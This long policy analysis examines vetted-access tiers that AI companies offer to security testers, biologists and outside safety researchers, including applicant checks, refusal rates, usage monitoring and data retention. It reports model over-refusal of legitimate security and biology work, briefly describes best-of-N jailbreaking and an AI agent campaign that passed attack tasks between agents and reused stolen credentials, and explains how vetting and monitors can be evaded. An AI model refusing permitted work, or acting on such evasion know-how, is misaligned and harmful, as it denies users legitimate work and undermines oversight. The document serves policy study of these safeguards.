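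OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Even so, organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it. This in effect creates a third tier, although OpenAI plans to extend the model to all Red customers.

OpenAI has been just as cautious with its newest general models. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Blue members who want fewer refusals must now use an older model.

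### What OpenAI asks for

Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Individuals can't currently apply for Red, the upper tier. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, so it has since narrowed access to Red.

An organisation applying to OpenAI describes its security team, its planned work and the account it will use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Assessing that last criterion takes judgement, although the company argues for objective criteria. Anthropic initially chose members itself, but now publishes a much more specific list of evidence than OpenAI does.

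OpenAI forbids members of every tier from testing systems without permission or beyond what they have permission to do. In May, the company gave credential theft as an example of what its model safeguards still blocked. In August, it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber helping with a request for a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts browser cookies, which can keep a user logged in to websites. A thief would want the same tool, but using it is theft only if the computer's owner hasn't agreed, so the rule about permission matters more than any list of banned techniques.

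The table compares the tiers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Work it opens | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; description of work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of a testing team or firm, such as certificates, accreditation or past work | Penetration tests, exploits, attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
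| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems; tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, with permission | 25 | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and security key, or a review of the organisation | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None published | None published |
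| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned work | Advanced security tests and research on flaws | None published | None published |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Red organisations | Separate approval and a verified security set-up | As for Red, with the strongest model | None published | None published |

### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a five-person firm tests hospitals' security. It registered as a business three years ago and has no accreditation. It wants to use an AI model to write exploits and try them on a client's servers.

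Anthropic requires the testing firm to apply, rather than the hospital that hires it. This partly solves the contractor problem, because the check applies to the people who will use the model. The firm needs Red Team Access and must apply through a business account. It must also confirm that it has the required logins, devices, network limits and background checks, which may be the hardest part for a company of five.

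Anthropic then offers two ways to prove that the firm does real testing work. The first needs only one item in the firm's own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A firm with none of these must supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security
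- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The five-person firm could probably manage this. A freelancer who works alone would not have the two certified testers, and would need a CVE credit or an accreditation to get more than Defense Access.

Credit for finding a CVE may not remain a good test of skill. It was strong evidence when finding a flaw took an expert weeks of work, but AI models now find flaws in large numbers. A newcomer could use a model to earn the credit that opens a higher tier.

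While Anthropic reviews the application, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. Approval for Red Team Access covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval, which is meant to take about a week, before it can work for the hospital. The firm's staff can then use Claude and give the hospital a reviewed report, but the hospital can't prompt Claude directly.

OpenAI requires less paperwork at the start. An administrator submits one application covering the firm's use of the API, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The firm would probably start with Blue and request Red in order to attack live servers. It can't tell in advance whether two certificates and a client reference would be enough, and buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Its testers must also switch Daybreak on before sending a request, because OpenAI leaves it off by default.

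OpenAI lets members test other people's systems with explicit permission, but it forbids the use of Daybreak in "customer-facing workflows". It is also unclear which rule covers a test that a hospital has paid for, so the firm would be wise to ask.

Anthropic's process takes longer to prepare for, but its detailed list of requirements lets an applicant firm see what it lacks and work on it. Fraudsters can also use the list to learn what to forge. OpenAI discloses less, and its support staff won't explain the checks behind a failed verification. This makes fraud harder, but it also makes it harder for honest applicants to resolve a mistaken rejection.

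### Promotion takes a new application

Members of either programme can apply for a higher tier. Reviewers may look at how an applicant has used the model, but neither company publishes a rule that good conduct earns promotion or promises that a clean record will count. A firm that has used Defense Access for a year without incident must produce the same certificates or accreditation as a new member.

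OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) suggests a more graduated scheme, stating that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". But when the company added tiers in April, it invited members to seek more access by giving fuller proof that they were security professionals, and didn't offer to promote them for using the first tier well.

These are therefore mainly credential tiers, in which a party's position depends on what it can prove about itself. If members moved up by behaving well, a patient cheat could reach Red Team Access by waiting on the tier below. Under credential tiers, the cheat needs a real testing firm or a convincing fake one. But this system disadvantages people like the freelancer, who may be skilled and honest but can't make up for missing credentials with years of good conduct.

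Anthropic lets rejected applicants for access reapply after seven days. This is fair to a firm that uploaded the wrong document, but it would also allow someone with forged papers about 50 attempts a year unless Anthropic noticed the pattern.

### How members lose access

Demotion is much less formal than promotion. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing access is a milder penalty than removal, like the middle steps of an enforcement pyramid. But Anthropic's guide doesn't list penalties for specific offences or say when a removed member can return. Members therefore can't easily predict the penalty for a violation, which weakens the deterrent for anyone who expects leniency.

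OpenAI can also move a user below the standard level of access. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This lets OpenAI respond to suspicious behaviour without closing the account.

Companies also demote users for reasons other than misuse. OpenAI gave individual members until 1 October to register a physical security key. Those who don't meet the requirement return to standard access but keep their ChatGPT accounts, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. If a member later removes the key, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the member must fix the problem, repeat the identity check and go through another review.

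OpenAI's notice tells members which requirement they no longer meet. This is better than the US Unverified List, which gives no reason for a listing.

OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. A new check is reasonable if a provider is unsure whether it checked these people properly. But it would be fairer to review their applications first, since some will have been in the middle of urgent work.

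### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which customers get access even when another company hosts the model and bills the customer. Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing at its launch, and both now sell access to Anthropic's tiers through their cloud services. Customers still need Anthropic's approval and have to link their cloud accounts to it. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Amazon, whose Bedrock service offers Daybreak only to customers that OpenAI has approved.

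Google and Microsoft have also restricted access to some tools, but each scheme has a single approval step rather than the multiple tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI now have. In April 2025 Google offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals for research. Microsoft has let Azure cloud customers apply to weaken or switch off the content filters on the OpenAI models it hosts. That process covers harmful content in general rather than hacking.

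### Complaints about blocked work

Many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face, for example, had trouble with its attack logs. Anthropic acknowledges that its general models block most security work and says it deliberately set their filters conservatively. It directs professionals to the verification programme and is trying to reduce wrongful blocks on people who are just writing secure code.

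Anthropic warns approved members that its model may still refuse work their tier allows, and that reviews for Red Team Access are running late because of high demand. OpenAI's models can also block an approved member's request if it looks like offensive hacking or is too ambiguous. The company asks members to report clearly defensive requests that its filters blocked, and to include the exact error message and a short description of the task.

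Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which they could use only after vetting, persistently refused their requests. OpenAI's fullest response was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which raised the completion rate from 57.3% to 95.0%. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company that tried the new model early, said fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI published that comment in its announcement, so it is weak evidence of what customers in general think.

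The completion rate measures only how often the model does what a user asks. A model that never refused anything would score 100%, even if some requests came from someone with a stolen login. To show that Red separates authorised work from attacks, OpenAI would also need to report how often the model stops a member who goes beyond the permitted targets.

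## How do scientists and outside safety researchers get trusted access?

A penetration tester gets permission from the server's owner. Nobody can give a virologist that kind of permission, because an escaped virus could infect people who never agreed to the experiment. A provider therefore can't apply its hacking rule to biology, since that rule allows an exploit only when the target's owner has permitted it.

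The damage is also harder to undo. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

Biologists also have fewer credentials that would help an AI company decide whom to trust. A security tester can show a certificate in offensive security or a credit for finding a flaw. A laboratory can show its biosafety level. Stanford University's *APB Charge 2024* (2024) defines these levels, from 1 to 4, by the containment measures needed for work with a germ. The level shows that the laboratory can contain a germ, but not what its staff intend to do with it. Someone who designs proteins on a computer may not have a laboratory.

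Dangerous and useful work can look identical. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines also have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against.

Even a record of what someone asked a model may not show whether they meant harm. In September, Anthropic published a collection of misuse cases, which Campbell (2026) covered in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic blocked several scientists whose work could have helped someone make a biological weapon, but could not establish whether the scientists meant any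 harm.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that filtering content works poorly for biology because nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do. In the first tier of their proposal, research institutions vouch for users. A university knows its staff better than an AI company could, but it also has a reason to vouch for productive scientists, and a two-person biotech start-up may have nobody to vouch for it.

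### From a broad block to a verification programme

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from handling almost all biology requests. A classifier sent those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters for all restricted subjects combined were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But biologists triggered them far more often, and the rerouting drew a quick backlash from AI researchers, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing members and selected biology researchers, according to HLTH (2026).

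Anthropic's tests had suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere. The company could have waited for a more precise classifier, but it estimated that this would delay the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users with no interest in biology.

The classifier is based on written rules about which content to allow. Anthropic divides biology requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless ones. At first the classifier blocked nearly all biology requests. In August Anthropic consulted outside experts, rewrote the rules, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. It still blocks harmful and dual-use requests and some that are probably harmless, but now allows most questions about symptoms, test results and school biology.

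After the change, biology-related requests were switched to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, about 85% less often. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't include a figure for how many get through, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk rose. Professional biologists gained little, because virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules stayed blocked.

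Anthropic built the Life Sciences Verification Program for scientists with the US government. The programme in effect changes which requests the classifier blocks for vetted users, as Wybitul's credential scheme would. Members can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models that refuse fewer requests for professional research and development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that all other model safeguards stay in place.

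Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by 27 August. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the company was working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad. By 9 November, it described the programme as "recently expanded" and was inviting applications from organisations doing beneficial biomedical work (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The August and September announcements did not include the number of organisations that had joined.

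Members must normally accept 30 days of data retention. This could worry a drug company, whose prompts may reveal what it plans to patent. Anthropic is introducing a system that would allow zero data retention by running automated checks on records the customer stores. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an interim exemption for eligible members of the cyber programme who already have zero data retention, but mentions none for life scientists.

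Proving that one is a scientist is not enough to get past the filters. In August Anthropic offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Laboratory heads at universities and non-profit institutions could register and then add the rest of their group, but biologists and chemists on this plan still had to use Opus-class models. A separate scheme gives up to $50,000 in free credits per project, and its applicants also undergo what Anthropic calls a biosecurity assessment.

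The restrictions hinder science. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many drugs. In laboratory tests, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%.

With its model safeguards off, the newest Opus model comes close to Mythos on similar work. In a later test of protein design, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% this way and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. The test measures a useful skill rather than a dangerous one, but the result suggests a weakness in the fallback of sending risky requests to a weaker model. The fallback protects people only while that model is much weaker or has strict filters of its own.

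### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI offers biologists several routes to trusted access. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have a contract with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use. Members get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks requests connected with weapons. A second programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers OpenAI's main models and takes applications through a public form. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

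In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for proof of their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", such as an investor's check on a biotech company.

The form pays much more attention to insiders than the cyber programmes do. It asks an organisation to confirm that it has:

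- ways for staff to report misconduct, including anonymously
- regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

The organisation must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. These duties are sensible in a field where a trained insider may be the greatest danger. But the organisation itself attests that it meets them, and it has a reason to hesitate before reporting a colleague, because OpenAI can respond by suspending everyone's access.

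Google's closest earlier programmes cover particular scientific tools. In November 2024, Google let academics request the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, for non-commercial work. In February 2025, it invited research organisations to test its AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses. Google selects the users in both programmes, but neither was designed to make Gemini, its general model, refuse fewer requests from vetted biologists.

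### What should each tier open?

*BioTIER*, published in July 2026 by researchers mostly at the non-profit SecureBio, offers a way to decide which biological content belongs in which tier. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Example | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | How to obtain a live high-risk germ | Nobody, apart from vetted researchers checking that a model no longer knows it |
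| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified scientists under their institution's oversight |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times without claiming any credentials, so a model should have refused everything in the first two sets and answered everything in the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the highest share of restricted prompts, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the open ones. Most of the open prompts it failed to answer were harmless questions about risky subjects. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the restricted prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the open prompts.

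A provider planning a tier for verified scientists would need separate refusal scores for catastrophic and dual-use prompts, because models that behave very differently can get the same combined score. A model that refused every catastrophic prompt and answered every dual-use one would score 62.6%. Another model could get the same score by refusing every dual-use prompt and answering about 60% of the catastrophic ones.

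The results also changed quickly. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from an outer filter that had produced none in May. For a scientist who joined a programme in May, its advantage over an ordinary account might have been much larger or smaller by July.

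DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, which may weaken the case for refusing them elsewhere. However, *BioTIER* counts wrong answers too, and a wrong protocol could waste an attacker's time. *BioTIER* also cites a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall help with laboratory work. That trial is weak evidence about Fable 5, which Anthropic says can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks.

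*BioTIER* notes that verification based on a scientist's institution exists in related fields but "has not been systematically deployed for AI biosecurity". The obstacles it lists include shared logins, forged identities, uneven oversight between institutions, and the difficulty of verifying intent. The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes are a start, but each company still decides for itself where to draw the boundary and what evidence to accept.

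### How the United States licenses dangerous germs

*BioTIER* also labels prompts about "select agents", so that a provider could restrict those prompts even for verified scientists. Select agents are more than 60 germs and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola, that US laboratories may hold only under the Federal Select Agent Program.

The programme grew out of a 1995 case in which a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by post, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. Congress regulated shipments of listed agents in 1996, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses them.

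A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. It lists the agents it wants, the rooms where it will keep them, the work it plans and the people who will have access. It also names a responsible official, who answers for its compliance. Inspectors visit before the government approves the registration, which lasts up to three years. The laboratory needs further approval to add an agent, a room or a person.

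The FBI separately checks everyone who will have access for disqualifying grounds listed in law, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or suspected links to terrorism. The FBI's approval also lasts up to three years. A scientist therefore needs both a registered laboratory and a personal clearance, and loses access on leaving the laboratory.

A clean criminal record is weak evidence of a person's future intentions. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist who worked legitimately with anthrax sent the 2001 anthrax letters, but he died before the case could be tried. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and watch for warning signs afterwards.

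Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any records, which American export officers cannot do at a foreign factory. Laboratories need approval for each transfer of a biological agent and must report any theft, loss or accidental release. But an inventory is less conclusive than for uranium, because a scientist can take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more.

The government can suspend or revoke a registration if a laboratory breaks the rules or if public safety requires it. The laboratory must then stop work immediately and secure its agents, and has 30 days to appeal. In 2007 the CDC suspended this research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis. The university later paid a $1 million fine. In 2019 the CDC halted similar work at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick, because of problems decontaminating wastewater.

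AI providers could copy much of this scheme, particularly the separate checks on institutions and individuals, the fixed grounds for refusal and the right of appeal. OpenAI's biology terms, by contrast, let it suspend a member at its "sole discretion" and do not describe an appeal process.

The programme would be less useful as a ready-made credential. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties beyond this programme, which covers only the listed agents. A scientist who works with other germs, or only with computer models, has no such licence. The government also keeps the identities of registered laboratories confidential, so an AI company would need the government's help to confirm that a laboratory is registered.

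### Access for people who study the models

Outside safety researchers have a different problem, because they often try to make the model misbehave. Someone testing whether Claude can be tricked into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus sends the same prompts as someone who wants to grow it.

Many studies need only an ordinary account. *BioTIER*, for example, measured refusals with one. But researchers can't use an ordinary account to test what a model would do if its filters failed, and they may need the model's weights to study why it behaves as it does. Companies let a few chosen evaluators use models without those filters, but they rarely give outsiders the weights.

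The company being examined usually chooses its outside evaluators. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test its cyber model safeguards, and the company Gray Swan ran automated tests. Governments have a stronger position, but they too have relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let a US government institute test major new models before and after release.

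METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got unusually good access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. Some review is reasonable when a report may contain trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether the review softened the findings.

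Academics without such an arrangement can apply for free credits; OpenAI, for instance, has offered researchers up to $1,000. Credits pay for prompts but don't loosen filters, and some defences hinder research. In September Anthropic stopped new API accounts from keeping the record of Claude's thinking when they edit earlier parts of a conversation, because people had used this technique for distillation. Safety researchers make similar edits to see how a model reacts to a false step in its own reasoning.

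Access often depends on reputation rather than a formal credential. SecureBio, for example, considers requests for the *BioTIER* data from organisations with a track record in AI safety research. This keeps dangerous prompts away from strangers, but it also makes access harder for new research groups, which need it to build a track record.

### When the company can close the account

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) says the company may limit, suspend or end a user's access if it suspects a violation. Anthropic needs this power to stop attackers quickly, but a company with this power can also silence a critic, or interrupt honest research by mistake. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney also closed the new accounts he opened to continue his work.

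A company can have this effect without banning anyone, because an evaluator that depends on early access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Funding can create a similar pressure. Several AI firms helped fund the development of *BioTIER*, which says its funders had no role in its methods or analysis. Its results reflect badly on several leading developers, which is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't name the firms that funded it.

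In March 2024 more than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for two protections, known as safe harbours. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts. Because attackers would claim to be researchers, the proposal behind the letter suggested that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could set up a fair way to appeal suspensions.

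American law only partly protects outside researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge researchers for good-faith security work under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it covers searches for security flaws more clearly than tests for racial bias or dangerous biological capabilities. In October 2024 the government refused to exempt research on bias in generative AI from the copyright rules against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that account bans and similar obstacles came from companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not change. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

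In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard commitment that organisations can adopt to authorise good-faith research on their AI systems and promise not to take legal action over it. The commitment protects researchers only if the system's owner has adopted it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access, in some cases including a version with the fewest model safeguards. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as responsible disclosure. This promise should prevent a company from closing an evaluator's account over an unwelcome result. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing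 evaluators, so it can still refuse access to critics.

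## What can a provider check before and after it grants access?

An AI provider can check the same five things about an outside evaluator, a virologist and a penetration tester: identity, ownership, competence, authorisation for the particular job, and later conduct. Each applicant would submit different documents. The table applies the five checks to the tester who wants an exploit for a hospital's server.

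| Check | Typical evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport and live photograph | The applicant is a particular real person | Whom the person works for, and why they want access |
| Ownership | Company registration and a list of shareholders | The testing firm exists, and who controls it on paper | Whether a named owner is acting for somebody else |
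| Competence | Security certificate, published research or past reports | The tester can do the work | What the tester will use the skill for |
| Authorisation | Signed permission from the hospital, with systems and dates | The hospital agreed to this test | Whether the tester will keep to it |
| Conduct | Prompts, outputs and login records | What the tester asked and what the model answered | What the tester did with the answer elsewhere |

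### What each kind of evidence proves

An identity check makes a later ban harder to escape, but it doesn't show what the person plans to do. An extortionist with no criminal record can pass one with a genuine passport.

Similarly, a registration number shows that a company exists, but not who controls it. To find that out, a provider has to trace the shareholders, and even then a shareholder may be holding the stake for someone else.

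Certificates are better evidence of skill. The OSCP, one of those Anthropic accepts, requires candidates to break into practice machines during an exam that lasts about a day. A certificate requirement keeps out beginners, who may gain the most from a model that writes exploits for them, but it doesn't keep out extortionists who can pass the exam.

Authorisation comes closest to separating the tester from the extortionist, because the hospital would never agree to the extortionist's attack. Anthropic requires a company's in-house testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation describes the team's usual practice, so it can't prove that a particular test has permission. For stronger proof, a provider could ask for the signed permission for each job, then phone the hospital on a number from a public directory. That would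 be slow for a firm with a dozen clients, and probably worth the delay only for the most dangerous work.

The source of the evidence matters as much as its type. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own page, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An applicant can edit a screenshot much more easily than a certification body's directory.

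None of these checks shows intent. A tester could have a valid passport, an honest employer, a good certificate and the hospital's permission, and still plan to sell the exploit. Requiring all of them does make lying harder, because an outsider would have to forge several documents that agree with one another, but it does much less to stop a real tester who turns dishonest.

### Why most flagged applicants are honest

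Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier and 10 of them are malicious, the same 1 in 1,000 as in the earlier examples. The provider's check flags 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the rest:

malicious applicants flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9

honest applicants flagged = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The check catches 9 of the 10 malicious applicants, but it also wrongly flags about 500 honest ones, because there are so many more of them. As a result, fewer than 2% of the roughly 509 people it flags are malicious.

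This check is still useful. About 1 in 9,500 of the people it passes is malicious, so a tier of 50 would have roughly a 0.5% chance of including a malicious member, compared with 5% without the check. But if the provider rejected everyone it flagged, it would turn away about 55 honest applicants for each malicious one. Many of those honest applicants would be defenders with unusual documents, such as a freelancer or a hospital in a country whose company register isn't online.

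A provider therefore has good reason to review flagged applications, but not to reject them on the flag alone. At half an hour per file, one reviewer would need more than six weeks to read all 509. If reviewers rejected 90% of the malicious applicants they saw and 5% of the honest ones, they would reject about 8 malicious people and 25 honest ones, compared with 500 honest ones if everyone flagged were rejected. However, about one of the nine flagged malicious applicants would now gain access, in addition to the one the check missed.

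These figures hold only if the reviewers and the check make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same forged certificate, the reviewers will add little, so they need new evidence, such as a call to the hospital. Reviewers who see only flagged files also can't catch a malicious applicant the check didn't flag.

Repeat applications make the check weaker. A malicious applicant with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts, unless the provider connects the attempts or the same forgery fails every time. With Anthropic's seven-day wait between applications, seven attempts would take six weeks.

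In practice, a provider doesn't know what share of malicious applicants its checks catch. It can estimate how many honest people it flags by reviewing a random sample, but a malicious applicant who gets through looks like any other member until something goes wrong. A provider could get a rough estimate of the share it catches by hiring people to apply with false papers.

### How a provider inspects a hosted model

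By inspecting how people use a model, a provider can find those its entry checks missed. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days by default, including for business customers that previously had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, automated systems scan this data and flag possible harm. By default no employee can read a conversation, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

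OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm.

Providers want to keep a record of requests because they can miss an attack if they check each request on its own. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. One version might look like an odd mistake, but hundreds in an afternoon are clearly deliberate. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a less obvious pattern, in which questions that each look like ordinary research may together amount to an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic's September threat report included an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an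 AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

Monitoring after access is granted has the same base-rate problem. Suppose the provider admits the 9,491 or so people who passed the entry check, one of them malicious. Each month an automated monitor flags the malicious member with 90% probability and each honest member with 1% probability. It would flag about 95 honest people a month and, most months, the malicious one. Better classifiers reduce the number of false flags, but the provider would still need a reviewer. Anthropic reported in its Fable 5.1 announcement that its newest security filters block 60% fewer harmless requests. With the same improvement, this monitor would still flag about 38 honest people a month.

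A reviewer can then compare the flagged conversation with the purpose the provider approved. If the tester has permission to attack the hospital's patient-record server in March, that permission doesn't cover a request in May for an exploit against a drug company's network. The tester may have a new client, so the reviewer should start at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid by asking the tester about the request.

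This comparison works best on users who are careless about what they reveal. An exploit for common software doesn't have to contain anyone's address, and a user who intends to attack a drug company can call the company's server "the test server". The provider could ask for a list of approved systems in advance and block the model's tools from connecting to any others. That would limit attacks the model carries out itself, but it wouldn't stop a user from copying an exploit and running it on another computer.

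### Customers who can't share their data

The same logs would also expose honest customers' secrets. A hospital's prompts could contain patient records and a list of weaknesses in its network. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many businesses must follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports or information that could move a share price. A bank that lets another company store such data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts.

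Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, particularly if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention on its frontier models. About two weeks later Anthropic announced a way to meet its safety needs without itself holding the data, and temporarily exempted eligible customers from the rule.

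Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the exemption to a customer's internal business uses. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including for misuse. Under ordinary zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results but generally not the text that produced them. For example, it might know that an account triggered the hacking classifier 40 times in a week but be unable to read the requests to check whether the classifier was right.

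### Anthropic's customer-held logs

Anthropic's long-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it opened for public testing in November. The customer can store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as an attempt to develop a cyberweapon or the use of a stolen login, but its staff can't read the conversations.

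When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they send the customer's security team what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that a case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

This division of work is sensible for a large bank or hospital. If someone steals an employee's login, the customer is the victim and wants to know quickly. Its staff can also ask the employee about a doubtful flag in person, which resolves it better than reading a transcript remotely.

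But the design assumes that the customer is honest. If the testing firm is a front for extortionists, alerts sent to its security team would warn them that the monitor had flagged their activity. A provider should therefore offer customer-held logs only after stronger checks on the organisation, and should keep enough information about flags to suspend an account without the customer's help.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

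OpenAI's version gives the provider a little more information. Under Private Safety Processing, automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see the conversation, but a customer can choose to share it to appeal.

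*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's technical guide. The system saves an interaction if a classifier flags it or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage for 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are.

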